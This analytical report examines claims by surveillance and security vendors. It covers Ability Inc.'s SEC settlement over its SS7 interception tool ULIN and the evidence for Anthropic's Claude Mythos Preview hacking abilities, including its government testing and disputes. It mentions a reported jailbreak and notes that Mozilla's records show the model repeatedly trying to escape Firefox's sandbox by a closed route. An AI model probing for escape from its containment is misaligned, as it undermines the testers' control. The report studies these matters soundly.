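### What Ability admitted and what the court decided

On May 2, 2016, Ability acknowledged in its annual report that an unrelated supplier owned ULIN and that all its ULIN sales depended on a resale agreement. Its shares fell 33% that day, from $7.32 to $4.90. The company also disclosed a weak fourth quarter and corrected its accounts for 2012 to 2015, so the ULIN news explains only part of the fall. The SEC estimated that Cambridge's shareholders eventually lost about $60 million.

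The SEC's case ended in 2023 without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Anatoly Hurgin* (2023) records that Hurgin agreed to the outcome "without admitting or denying the allegations". The judgment treats the allegations as admitted only for bankruptcy purposes, so that he cannot use bankruptcy to escape the debt. It also bars him from serving as an officer or director of companies with securities registered in the United States. Aurovsky and the two Ability companies settled on similar terms, but Aurovsky was not banned.

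The court ordered each man to give up about $12.2 million, including interest. The companies' share was about $25.5 million, according to an NYU database of enforcement cases. But all these debts count as paid once the SEC receives $6.5 million, about a ninth of the shareholders' estimated loss, from a single escrow account. Ability had separately settled an investor class action for $3 million, most of which came from its insurance.

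So no court has ruled on whether Hurgin or Aurovsky committed fraud. But the claim that Ability owned ULIN is known to be false, because the company's own annual report contradicts it.

### What ULIN could do

Ability's product, ULIN, exploited long-known weaknesses in Signaling System 7, which phone companies use to route calls between their networks. According to Ability, a customer who knew only a target's phone number could listen to calls, read texts and locate the phone, without being nearby or asking the phone company for help. The SEC did not accuse Ability of lying about whether ULIN worked.

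Forbes' *For US$ 20M, These Israeli Hackers Will Spy on Any Phone* (2016) asked outside experts about these claims. Drew Porter of the consultancy Red Mesa reviewed the manual and said such a system was technically feasible. Karsten Nohl of Security Research Labs said this kind of interception was probably the most powerful then available, but that some phone companies had installed firewalls against it and many more would that year. The article does not report that either expert tested ULIN. Their comments make it likely that a product like this could work on some networks, but do not show how often ULIN succeeded.

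At the time, Ability had sold one ULIN system and was treating the customer as a beta test. The price was at the low end of a range of $5 million to $20 million. Leaked sales data suggested that the buyer was Mexico, according to Privacy International's *Did Mexico Drop $5 Million On This 'Unlimited' Uber-Stealth Spy Tech?*. Ability's revenue fell from $52.2 million in 2015 to $16.5 million in 2016, and Ability Inc. said that customers were adopting ULIN "much slower" than it had expected.

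CyberScoop's *Israeli hacking firm Ability under SEC investigation, adding to its woes* took the poor sales as a sign that the advertising had significantly overstated what ULIN could do. That is possible, but agencies may also have been put off by the price, or reluctant to buy from a company whose investors were suing it. Ability later faced export restrictions too. Pick (2019), in *Defense Ministry Suspends Export License of Interception Company Ability Subsidiaries*, reported that Israel had suspended the licenses of two of its subsidiaries over violations of export law.

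Ability Inc.'s *2021 Periodic Report* describes ULIN more cautiously than Hurgin had in 2015. It says that the system needs only a phone number "in most cases" and usually does not need the phone company's involvement. This description is probably closer to what a customer could expect, although no independent evaluation of ULIN is publicly known.

### Misleading investors and misleading customers

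A police force that buys an interception system mainly needs it to work, while an investor also needs to know who will keep the money from selling it. Ability could therefore have misled its investors badly while selling customers a product that worked as promised. Barr's claims, by contrast, were about what he could do, and he aimed them at agencies that might hire him.

What Ability hid from investors also mattered to its customers, so the distinction is not complete. A government that paid millions for ULIN in 2015 was relying on Ability's three-year agreement with a supplier the government may not have known about. Customers also had reason to care about Ability's finances. In November 2019 the company signed contracts worth $9 million for its interception systems, and payment depended partly on acceptance tests. By the end of 2021 it had collected $5.7 million but had not yet recorded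 any revenue from the contracts, and it blamed pandemic travel restrictions for delays in completing such tests. It was insolvent by then, and acceptance tests could not protect the money customers had already paid.

Investors were less able than customers to judge ULIN, because they had only slides and Hurgin's statements, while an agency could ask for a demonstration or a trial.

### Overstatements that stay secret

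Barr's emails became public because he had provoked a group of hackers. Ability had to disclose who owned ULIN because it had listed its shares in the United States and needed to file audited accounts. If it had stayed private, it would have had no such duty, though it would also have had no public shareholders to mislead. Neither disclosure resulted from a customer complaint, and the fake exploit sold to Hacking Team also came to light only through a leak.

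Most sellers in this market avoid publicity and are not publicly traded, so their overstatements are much less likely to surface. Ability says it has sold to government bodies in about 50 countries but is usually not allowed to name its customers in sales materials. It lists this secrecy as a business risk because it cannot point to satisfied clients. The secrecy would also protect a seller with dissatisfied clients. An agency that has bought a bad product may also want to hide its mistake, or to avoid revealing what it was trying to monitor.

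So the small number of known cases is weak evidence of how common overstatement is. It could be widespread, or buyers could be catching most of it in private tests and refusing to pay.

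## Claude Mythos Preview: public evidence and private security customers

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, announced a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had in a few weeks found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, "in every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the general public. The same day, it named a list of well-known customers, which the company Ability was usually not allowed to do.

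### Who got access, and on what terms

The customers joined a program called Project Glasswing. Its eleven launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic said it was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

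Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, an average of about $2 million per organization. It also donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. This was five times the price that Pesoli and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. Amazon offered Mythos Preview to approved cloud customers on launch day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

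The credits worked like a free trial. Partners could run the model on their own software and have their engineers judge the results, which few spyware customers could do before they paid. Anthropic took little risk, because a customer that tests a model over the internet receives only the model's answers, while one that tests an exploit may be able to copy it.

Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they "did not explicitly train" the model to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, demand for hacking tools did not create this ability, though it may have influenced how Anthropic sold it. Outsiders can't check the statement, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out training on programming tasks that use the same skills.

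### Fixed flaws and sealed ones

Outsiders could most easily check the flaws that software makers had already fixed, because anyone can read the fix. Anthropic highlighted three examples. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a computer remotely. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. In the third, the model combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

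These examples show different abilities. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a computer but not take it over, and Carlini and colleagues thought that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The Linux case is better evidence of hacking ability, as is the model's exploit for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The model wrote that exploit by itself, and it gave full control to an attacker who had no account on the machine. The researchers also reported that the model found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

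Pesoli and colleagues caution against being impressed by a flaw's age. An old flaw may be hard to reach or of little use to an attacker, and others may have known about it for years without telling anyone.

In April, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. For some of these flaws and exploits, Anthropic published hashes, the same kind of fingerprint Miller used to protect his Linux exploit. It promised to release the underlying documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw to the software's maker. Until it does, readers have only Anthropic's word for what the documents contain, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files "could be empty".

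Anthropic later moved to a larger public ledger, which had 7,349 hashes by November 2. Withdrawn entries stay visible, so the company cannot quietly drop claims that fail. But the date beside each entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. An outsider can therefore be sure only that Anthropic had the document by the time it published the hash.

At first, outsiders had very little evidence to assess. In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, found 40 public vulnerability records that credited Anthropic's researchers, but only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

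### Mozilla's 271 flaws

Mozilla soon provided much better evidence. Version 150 of its Firefox browser, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 flaws from all sources that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

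More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, and Mozilla is unlikely to have put so much work into flaws that weren't real. It also published 12 of the detailed bug reports months earlier than usual so that other specialists could judge them.

Mozilla rates a flaw as high when ordinary browsing could trigger it and the resulting crash is of a dangerous kind. It generally doesn't build an exploit to test the flaw further, and the rating does not mean that an attacker could break into Firefox with that flaw alone. Attackers usually need to chain exploits for more than one flaw, and several of the published reports assume that the attacker is already inside Firefox's first layer of protection. Mozilla's records also show that the model repeatedly tried to escape by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

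Anthropic pointed out that 271 was more than ten times the number of flaws that Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. In between, Mozilla had also built a system that pointed a model at one file after another, made it prove each suspected flaw with a test, and removed duplicates. Mozilla credits both the better models and this system. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every one of the flaws. But no human team had found so many so fast.

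### From candidates to fixes

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Its public dashboard shows how many candidate flaws have reached each stage toward a fix (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures below for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that quoted the dashboard at the time. The November figures also include flaws found by other Claude models.

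| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Fixed, as a share of reports | 6% | 12% |
| Fixed, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Only a small share of the candidates have been fixed, but the rest may still be real vulnerabilities. Someone has to check each one, write a report and design a fix, and many maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

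By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and judged 94% of them real. But Anthropic engaged the firms and chose which candidates they saw, giving priority to the most serious. The 94% includes flaws that someone else had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside review. It acknowledges that the number of fixes is a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts.

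The model's severity ratings have held up less well. At launch, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. By late May, reviewers had checked 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real, but only 1,094 of these to be high or critical. Exact agreement in this group was therefore at most 69%, even excluding the false alarms.

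Software maintainers gave the flaws even lower severity ratings. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger about five months after the launch. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Maintainers know their own software best, but they may also be reluctant to call its flaws critical.

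Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws, while its ledger showed only 202. He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to help compile the ledger and had not checked it carefully enough. The mismatch made the total harder to trust, though it does not show that any particular reported flaw was false.

### What a real finding costs

Pesoli and colleagues offer a formula that shows why the number of candidates says little by itself:

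cost per real finding = (cost of generating candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of candidates × share that prove real)

Consider two hypothetical tools that each cost $10,000 to run. A specialist then spends an hour, at $150, checking each candidate.

| Illustrative figures | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share that prove real | 5% | 80% |
| Cost of generating them | $10,000 | $10,000 |
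| Cost of checking them | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Real flaws | 50 | 80 |
| Cost per real flaw | $3,200 | about $313 |

Tool B finds more real flaws than Tool A and costs about a tenth as much for each one, but Tool A's seller could still advertise that it found ten times as many candidates. A seller who reports only candidates leaves out most of what a customer would pay for.

The success rate also depends on whether all bugs count or only vulnerabilities. Before Mythos, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports of Firefox flaws found with Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues wrote that every one was a true positive. But *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counted only 22 vulnerabilities from this work, of which Mozilla rated 14 high severity. Both statements can be correct if the other 90 reports described real bugs that did not threaten security,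 in which case about 20% of the reports identified vulnerabilities.

Anthropic did not publish what this search cost. If it cost $10,000, which is within the range Pesoli and colleagues use for illustration, and rechecking each report took an hour at $150, the total would be $26,800. That is about $240 per report, $1,220 per vulnerability and $1,910 per high-severity vulnerability, so each useful result would cost several times as much as each report.

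Anthropic reported that running the model on OpenBSD's code about a thousand times cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, Pesoli and colleagues calculate a cost of at most $417 to $833 per finding before verification.

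At the rates that Anthropic's outside reviewers reported, Mythos Preview is much more like Tool B than Tool A, which is stronger evidence in its favor than the 37,966 candidates are. But the formula covers only the work up to confirming a flaw. To get the cost of a fix, Pesoli and colleagues add the work of preparing, reviewing and releasing it, much of which falls on unpaid maintainers.

All three authors have company ties: Pesoli and Cavallaro to Bynario, and Errico to Vanta. These ties may be relevant to their argument that good tooling matters as much as access to a top model, but they don't affect the arithmetic.

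### The British government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview soon after the announcement. One set of tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any expert-level challenge before April 2025.

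AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, and AISI estimated that people would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI's test was much better evidence than a staged demonstration, since AISI built the network and reported the failures as well as the successes. But the network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked common defensive tools. The model also started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second range,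 Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the failure is little evidence of how skilled it is with industrial systems.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones could easily be luck, since each test had only ten attempts. Finishing Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, is better evidence of progress. But neither range had active defenders, which was also the main limitation of the first tests.

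### "Fear-based marketing"

On the Core Memory podcast in April, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). He compared the announcement to telling you that a bomb was about to fall on you and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million" (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). Altman was not a neutral critic, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and has its own cybersecurity program, Daybreak.

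His joke also reverses who was paying. Anthropic promised its partners the $100 million in credits, although it hoped they would become paying customers later.

The charge is about both Anthropic's motives and whether its warnings were true. Anthropic gained publicity by warning people about its own product. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated the company's claims uncritically.

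Withholding the model is not good evidence of its ability. It fails Spence's test because a company loses fewer sales by withholding a mediocre model than by withholding a very good one. Buyers should therefore look for other evidence.

Anthropic's stated reason was safety. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that they worried most about the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic may have been both sincerely worried and pleased with the publicity. Later evidence cannot settle its motives, but it does support the claim that the model had this skill.

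### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

Another challenge came from AISLE, a company that has built its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost only $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, but another classified the code as safe.

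Fort had already done the searching for these models, while Anthropic's model had to find the OpenBSD flaw in a whole operating system. Fort acknowledged that he had not tested whether small models could do the job from start to finish. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the same objection and adds that the small models received hints about what to look for.

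Fort then ran a fairer test that a reader had suggested. He showed six models the fixed FreeBSD code three times each. Only one recognized every time that the code was safe, and three reported a flaw every time. Those three would have passed the original test even if they called all code vulnerable. Fort concluded that a good system has to catch such errors, which supports his main argument that the system around a model matters as much as the model.

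The record of Fort's company, AISLE, is better evidence for that argument. Its system has used a variety of models to find more than 180 publicly recorded flaws in over 30 projects. Fort writes in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its scan, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them. AISLE chose this example itself, and two systems that search the same code may well find different flaws. Still, the three flaws show that a customer did not need Mythos Preview to find serious problems that Anthropic had missed.

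The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had a similar experience. Mythos Preview examined curl after several other AI tools had scanned it, and reported five problems. Only one was a vulnerability, and it was minor. The lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no sign that the model found flaws better than the earlier tools.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains much of this disagreement by separating two abilities. The research group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. By this measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal because they looked at an earlier,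 weaker version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that both models had nearly mastered.

In Anthropic's own comparison, Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's code into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. But the test program lacked Firefox's sandbox, so neither model faced the kind of barrier that VUPEN had to break through at Pwn2Own. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had also built browser exploits that escaped the sandbox, but at launch the company offered only hashes as evidence.

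Epoch AI found it much harder to judge how far Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws. At 21 large organizations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organizations were also searching much harder, partly because Anthropic was giving them credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Epoch AI thought the main improvements were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered, though the maintainers' later ratings cast some doubt on the latter.

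The critics were largely right that other models could find many of these flaws, and that Anthropic's early counts made the flaws look more serious than maintainers later judged them to be. Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody has published a comparison in which several models search the same large body of code on the same budget. The critics' least supported claim is that the model's hacking ability was mostly hype, given the results from AISI and the tests of exploit writing.

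### What the partners reported, and what Anthropic sold next

By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered Mythos Preview's false-alarm rate better than human testers'. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

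Outsiders can check few of these figures, because most of the code and the flaws are private. Some partners also have a financial interest in the model, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to it through their cloud services. But a company that tests a model on its own code learns much more than the public does, and it has little reason to fool itself. The best public sign of what the partners learned would be how many kept using Mythos Preview once they had to pay for it, but Anthropic's announcements do not include that number.

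Anthropic built more products around this work. In the spring it launched Claude Security, which scans a business customer's code and suggests fixes. The tool used Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy, and customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws with the tool in three weeks. They fixed flaws faster than open-source maintainers did, largely because they were working on their own code.

Anthropic also set up a Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved security professionals use its models with fewer safeguards against hacking. On October 6, it expanded the program to three access levels and added a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members were to move to the Specialized Access level, and other security teams could apply for the level that suited their work.

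## Claude Mythos and the US government: customer, tester and regulator

Five weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a security risk. They had disagreed about what the military could use Claude for, not about its ability. Anthropic pointed out in a reply to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, that its models had supported the military on classified networks since June 2024.

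### A dispute over permitted uses

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes a later court opinion's account of how the dispute began. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until February 27 to drop these limits. Anthropic refused on February 26. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump announced in February that he had ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products.

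On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", which allowed the department to exclude it from its systems. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which made September 2 the final deadline.

Hegseth had implied that any company doing business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. But Amodei (2026) argued in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only customers who used Claude directly in their contracts with the department.

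Legal doubts had stopped several police forces from buying from Hacking Team, even when their officers were impressed. The US government wanted to do more with the product than the seller would allow, and a better demonstration could not have resolved either problem.

### Mythos at the National Security Agency

The April announcement still changed relations between Anthropic and the government. Nine days later, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were discussing how the government might use the new model. On April 17 Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, described these as the first talks about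 working together since the dispute.

Two days after that meeting, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using Mythos Preview. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect classified networks. It belongs to the department that had designated Anthropic a risk and whose lawyers were arguing in court that using the company's tools threatened national security. Axios relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said other parts of the department were using the model too. Neither explained what the NSA did with it. Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

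Evidence that American intelligence agencies used Mythos has since grown stronger. In June a senator referred to it in a public hearing, and a US official described the tests to the Associated Press. The NSA has declined to comment.

This use did not necessarily break the department's rules, because the removal order gave staff until September to comply. But it is odd to adopt a new Anthropic model while phasing out the company's products. Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, but CISA had no access to the model as of April 21, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026).

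In early June the Financial Times reported, again from anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* describes their job as adapting the model for particular operations. If the report is right, it is good evidence that the NSA thought well of Mythos, since an agency has little reason to bring in outside engineers to adapt a product that failed its tests.

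Whether the NSA has used Mythos to attack foreign networks is much less certain. The Financial Times report led to quite different summaries:

- Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) calls offensive use unconfirmed.
- Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, put it in the headline, though as a claim by someone else.
- Tom's Hardware later wrote that the engineers' work "could extend to" breaking into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

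In August, a headline on a Russian security site went further, claiming that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on the networks of Russia, China, North Korea and Iran (Antipov, 2026, *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*). That claim is also unconfirmed. Offensive use would not be surprising, since breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job, but the three summaries all rely on one anonymous report and add no evidence to it.

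### "Almost all of our classified systems"

Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the most dramatic claim about Mythos, though he had nothing to sell. On June 11 he told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an AP story, notes that Warner mentioned it only briefly. He was arguing for mandatory tests of advanced models before release, so a frightening example helped his case.

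The Economist quoted Warner accurately on June 14. About a week later the quotation spread on social media, where some users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. News sites changed it too. The headline *Mythos broke into all US NSA classified systems in hours* (Mishra, 2026) left out "almost" and attributed the systems to the NSA, where Warner had said "our". The headline *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) presented the break-in as a fact, although the article called the claims unverified.

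| Date in June 2026 | Who | What Mythos had supposedly done |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Warner, citing Rudd | Broken into "almost all of our classified systems" |
| 14 | The Economist | The same, in Warner's words |
| 21 | Mishra | Broken into all of the NSA's classified systems |
| About 21 | Social media users | Breached the NSA, with the agency's confirmation |
| 22 | Paganini and Tom's Hardware | Broken into almost all of the NSA's systems, which helped explain a government order the next day |
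| 23 | Unnamed US official, to the AP | Found certain vulnerabilities within hours |

Tom's Hardware seems to have wrongly linked the test to the government's June 12 order restricting Anthropic's newest models. It wrote that the test took place on June 11 and that Warner's quotation supplied the missing reason for the order. But June 11 was the date of the hearing, where Warner repeated something Rudd had already told him, so the test must have happened earlier. The concern that officials raised with Anthropic was also about a different model.

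Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, tried to correct the story on X. He said that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He inferred that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". Tom's Hardware reported this inference as fact and added that the other tools were "defensive" and the conditions were simulated.

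Joshi also passed on a message from a US official, who said Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, the official said the NSA had been red-teaming, in which authorized testers attack an organization's own systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. On June 23 an official told the AP much the same. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

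The difference between finding flaws in systems and breaking into them could be very large. Suppose, for illustration, that the testers aimed Mythos at 20 systems, and that within hours it found at least one flaw in 18 of them but got into only 4. A senator might be told, correctly, that Mythos found flaws in almost all the systems, but remember that it broke into them. The apparent success rate would then rise from 20% to 90%.

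Nobody outside the government can tell whether something like this happened. The official did not deny that Mythos exploited some of the flaws later, and what Rudd told Warner is not public. Both corrections came from unnamed officials, and an agency whose classified networks had just done badly in a test would have reason to prefer the milder version. The public also does not know how many systems the agencies tested, how much access the testers started with, or whether anyone was watching for intruders. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) concluded that only a small part of the story could be verified.

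The agencies themselves could have learned a great deal, because they tested the product on networks they owned and knew well.

Anthropic never said that Mythos had broken into classified systems, and it declined to comment when the AP asked. That probably made the claim more persuasive. Citizen Lab's reports had helped Hacking Team in the same way, but Citizen Lab published its evidence, while Warner relied only on a conversation.

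### The June 12 order

On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 itself went only to vetted customers. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, including its own employees, away from both models. The order used export controls, which restrict what companies may send or show to foreigners. The United States had applied such controls to computer hardware before, but never directly to an AI model. Anthropic said it had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

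According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not explain the concern. Officials told the company about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, that could let Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to review and fix some code. It said this had turned up a few minor, known bugs, which competitors' models could also find. More than 100 security specialists, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the order. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

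Anthropic benefited in April from stressing how unusual its model was, and in June, when it had a regulator to persuade, from making the hacking ability look ordinary. The two positions are compatible, since Fable 5 finding a few known bugs is little evidence of how well Mythos Preview writes exploits. NSO had similarly presented its ability differently to different audiences, publicly denying that it could hack American phones and then demonstrating to the FBI that it could.

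The order also affected the government's own work. One of Defense One's two unnamed sources said that some NSA analysts had learned they would lose access to Mythos 5. The other said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. Joshi's official said that the NSA's red teams had lost access altogether, because their authority to use Mythos came through Glasswing. But The Next Web wrote that the NSA had permission to keep using Mythos on classified networks. These accounts could all be true if they refer to different teams or versions of the model.

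The UK AI Security Institute, whose cyber ranges had provided some of the best public evidence about Mythos Preview, lost access to the new models while it was still evaluating them. Paganini also reported that the US government told its own body for evaluating dangerous AI abilities to stop publishing its reports. Independent evidence of what the models could do therefore became harder to get while officials were worried about those abilities.

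The government began easing its restrictions in late June, when it allowed more than 100 American companies and institutions to use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It removed the restrictions on both models on June 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic restored access to the models on July 1, after 19 days.

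### Access to agencies, but no peace with the Pentagon

Mythos made some agencies more eager to deal with Anthropic. On June 10, two days before the order, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were clamoring for the model while the White House gave them no guidance. By late June, CISA was among the agencies testing it, according to The Next Web. Axios found that even officials who disliked the company conceded that its tools could help national security.

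The Defense Department's leaders did not change their minds. On June 4 Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, named Mythos as an example of the "cyber weapons" that worried him, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). On June 15 the department announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported. By September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). All the reports of the NSA using Mythos date from before then.

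Anthropic has had mixed results in court. A federal judge in California ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) explains that the rulings can coexist because they concern parallel designations. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. At the start of December, Anthropic was no longer subject to the export order but was still on the department's blacklist.

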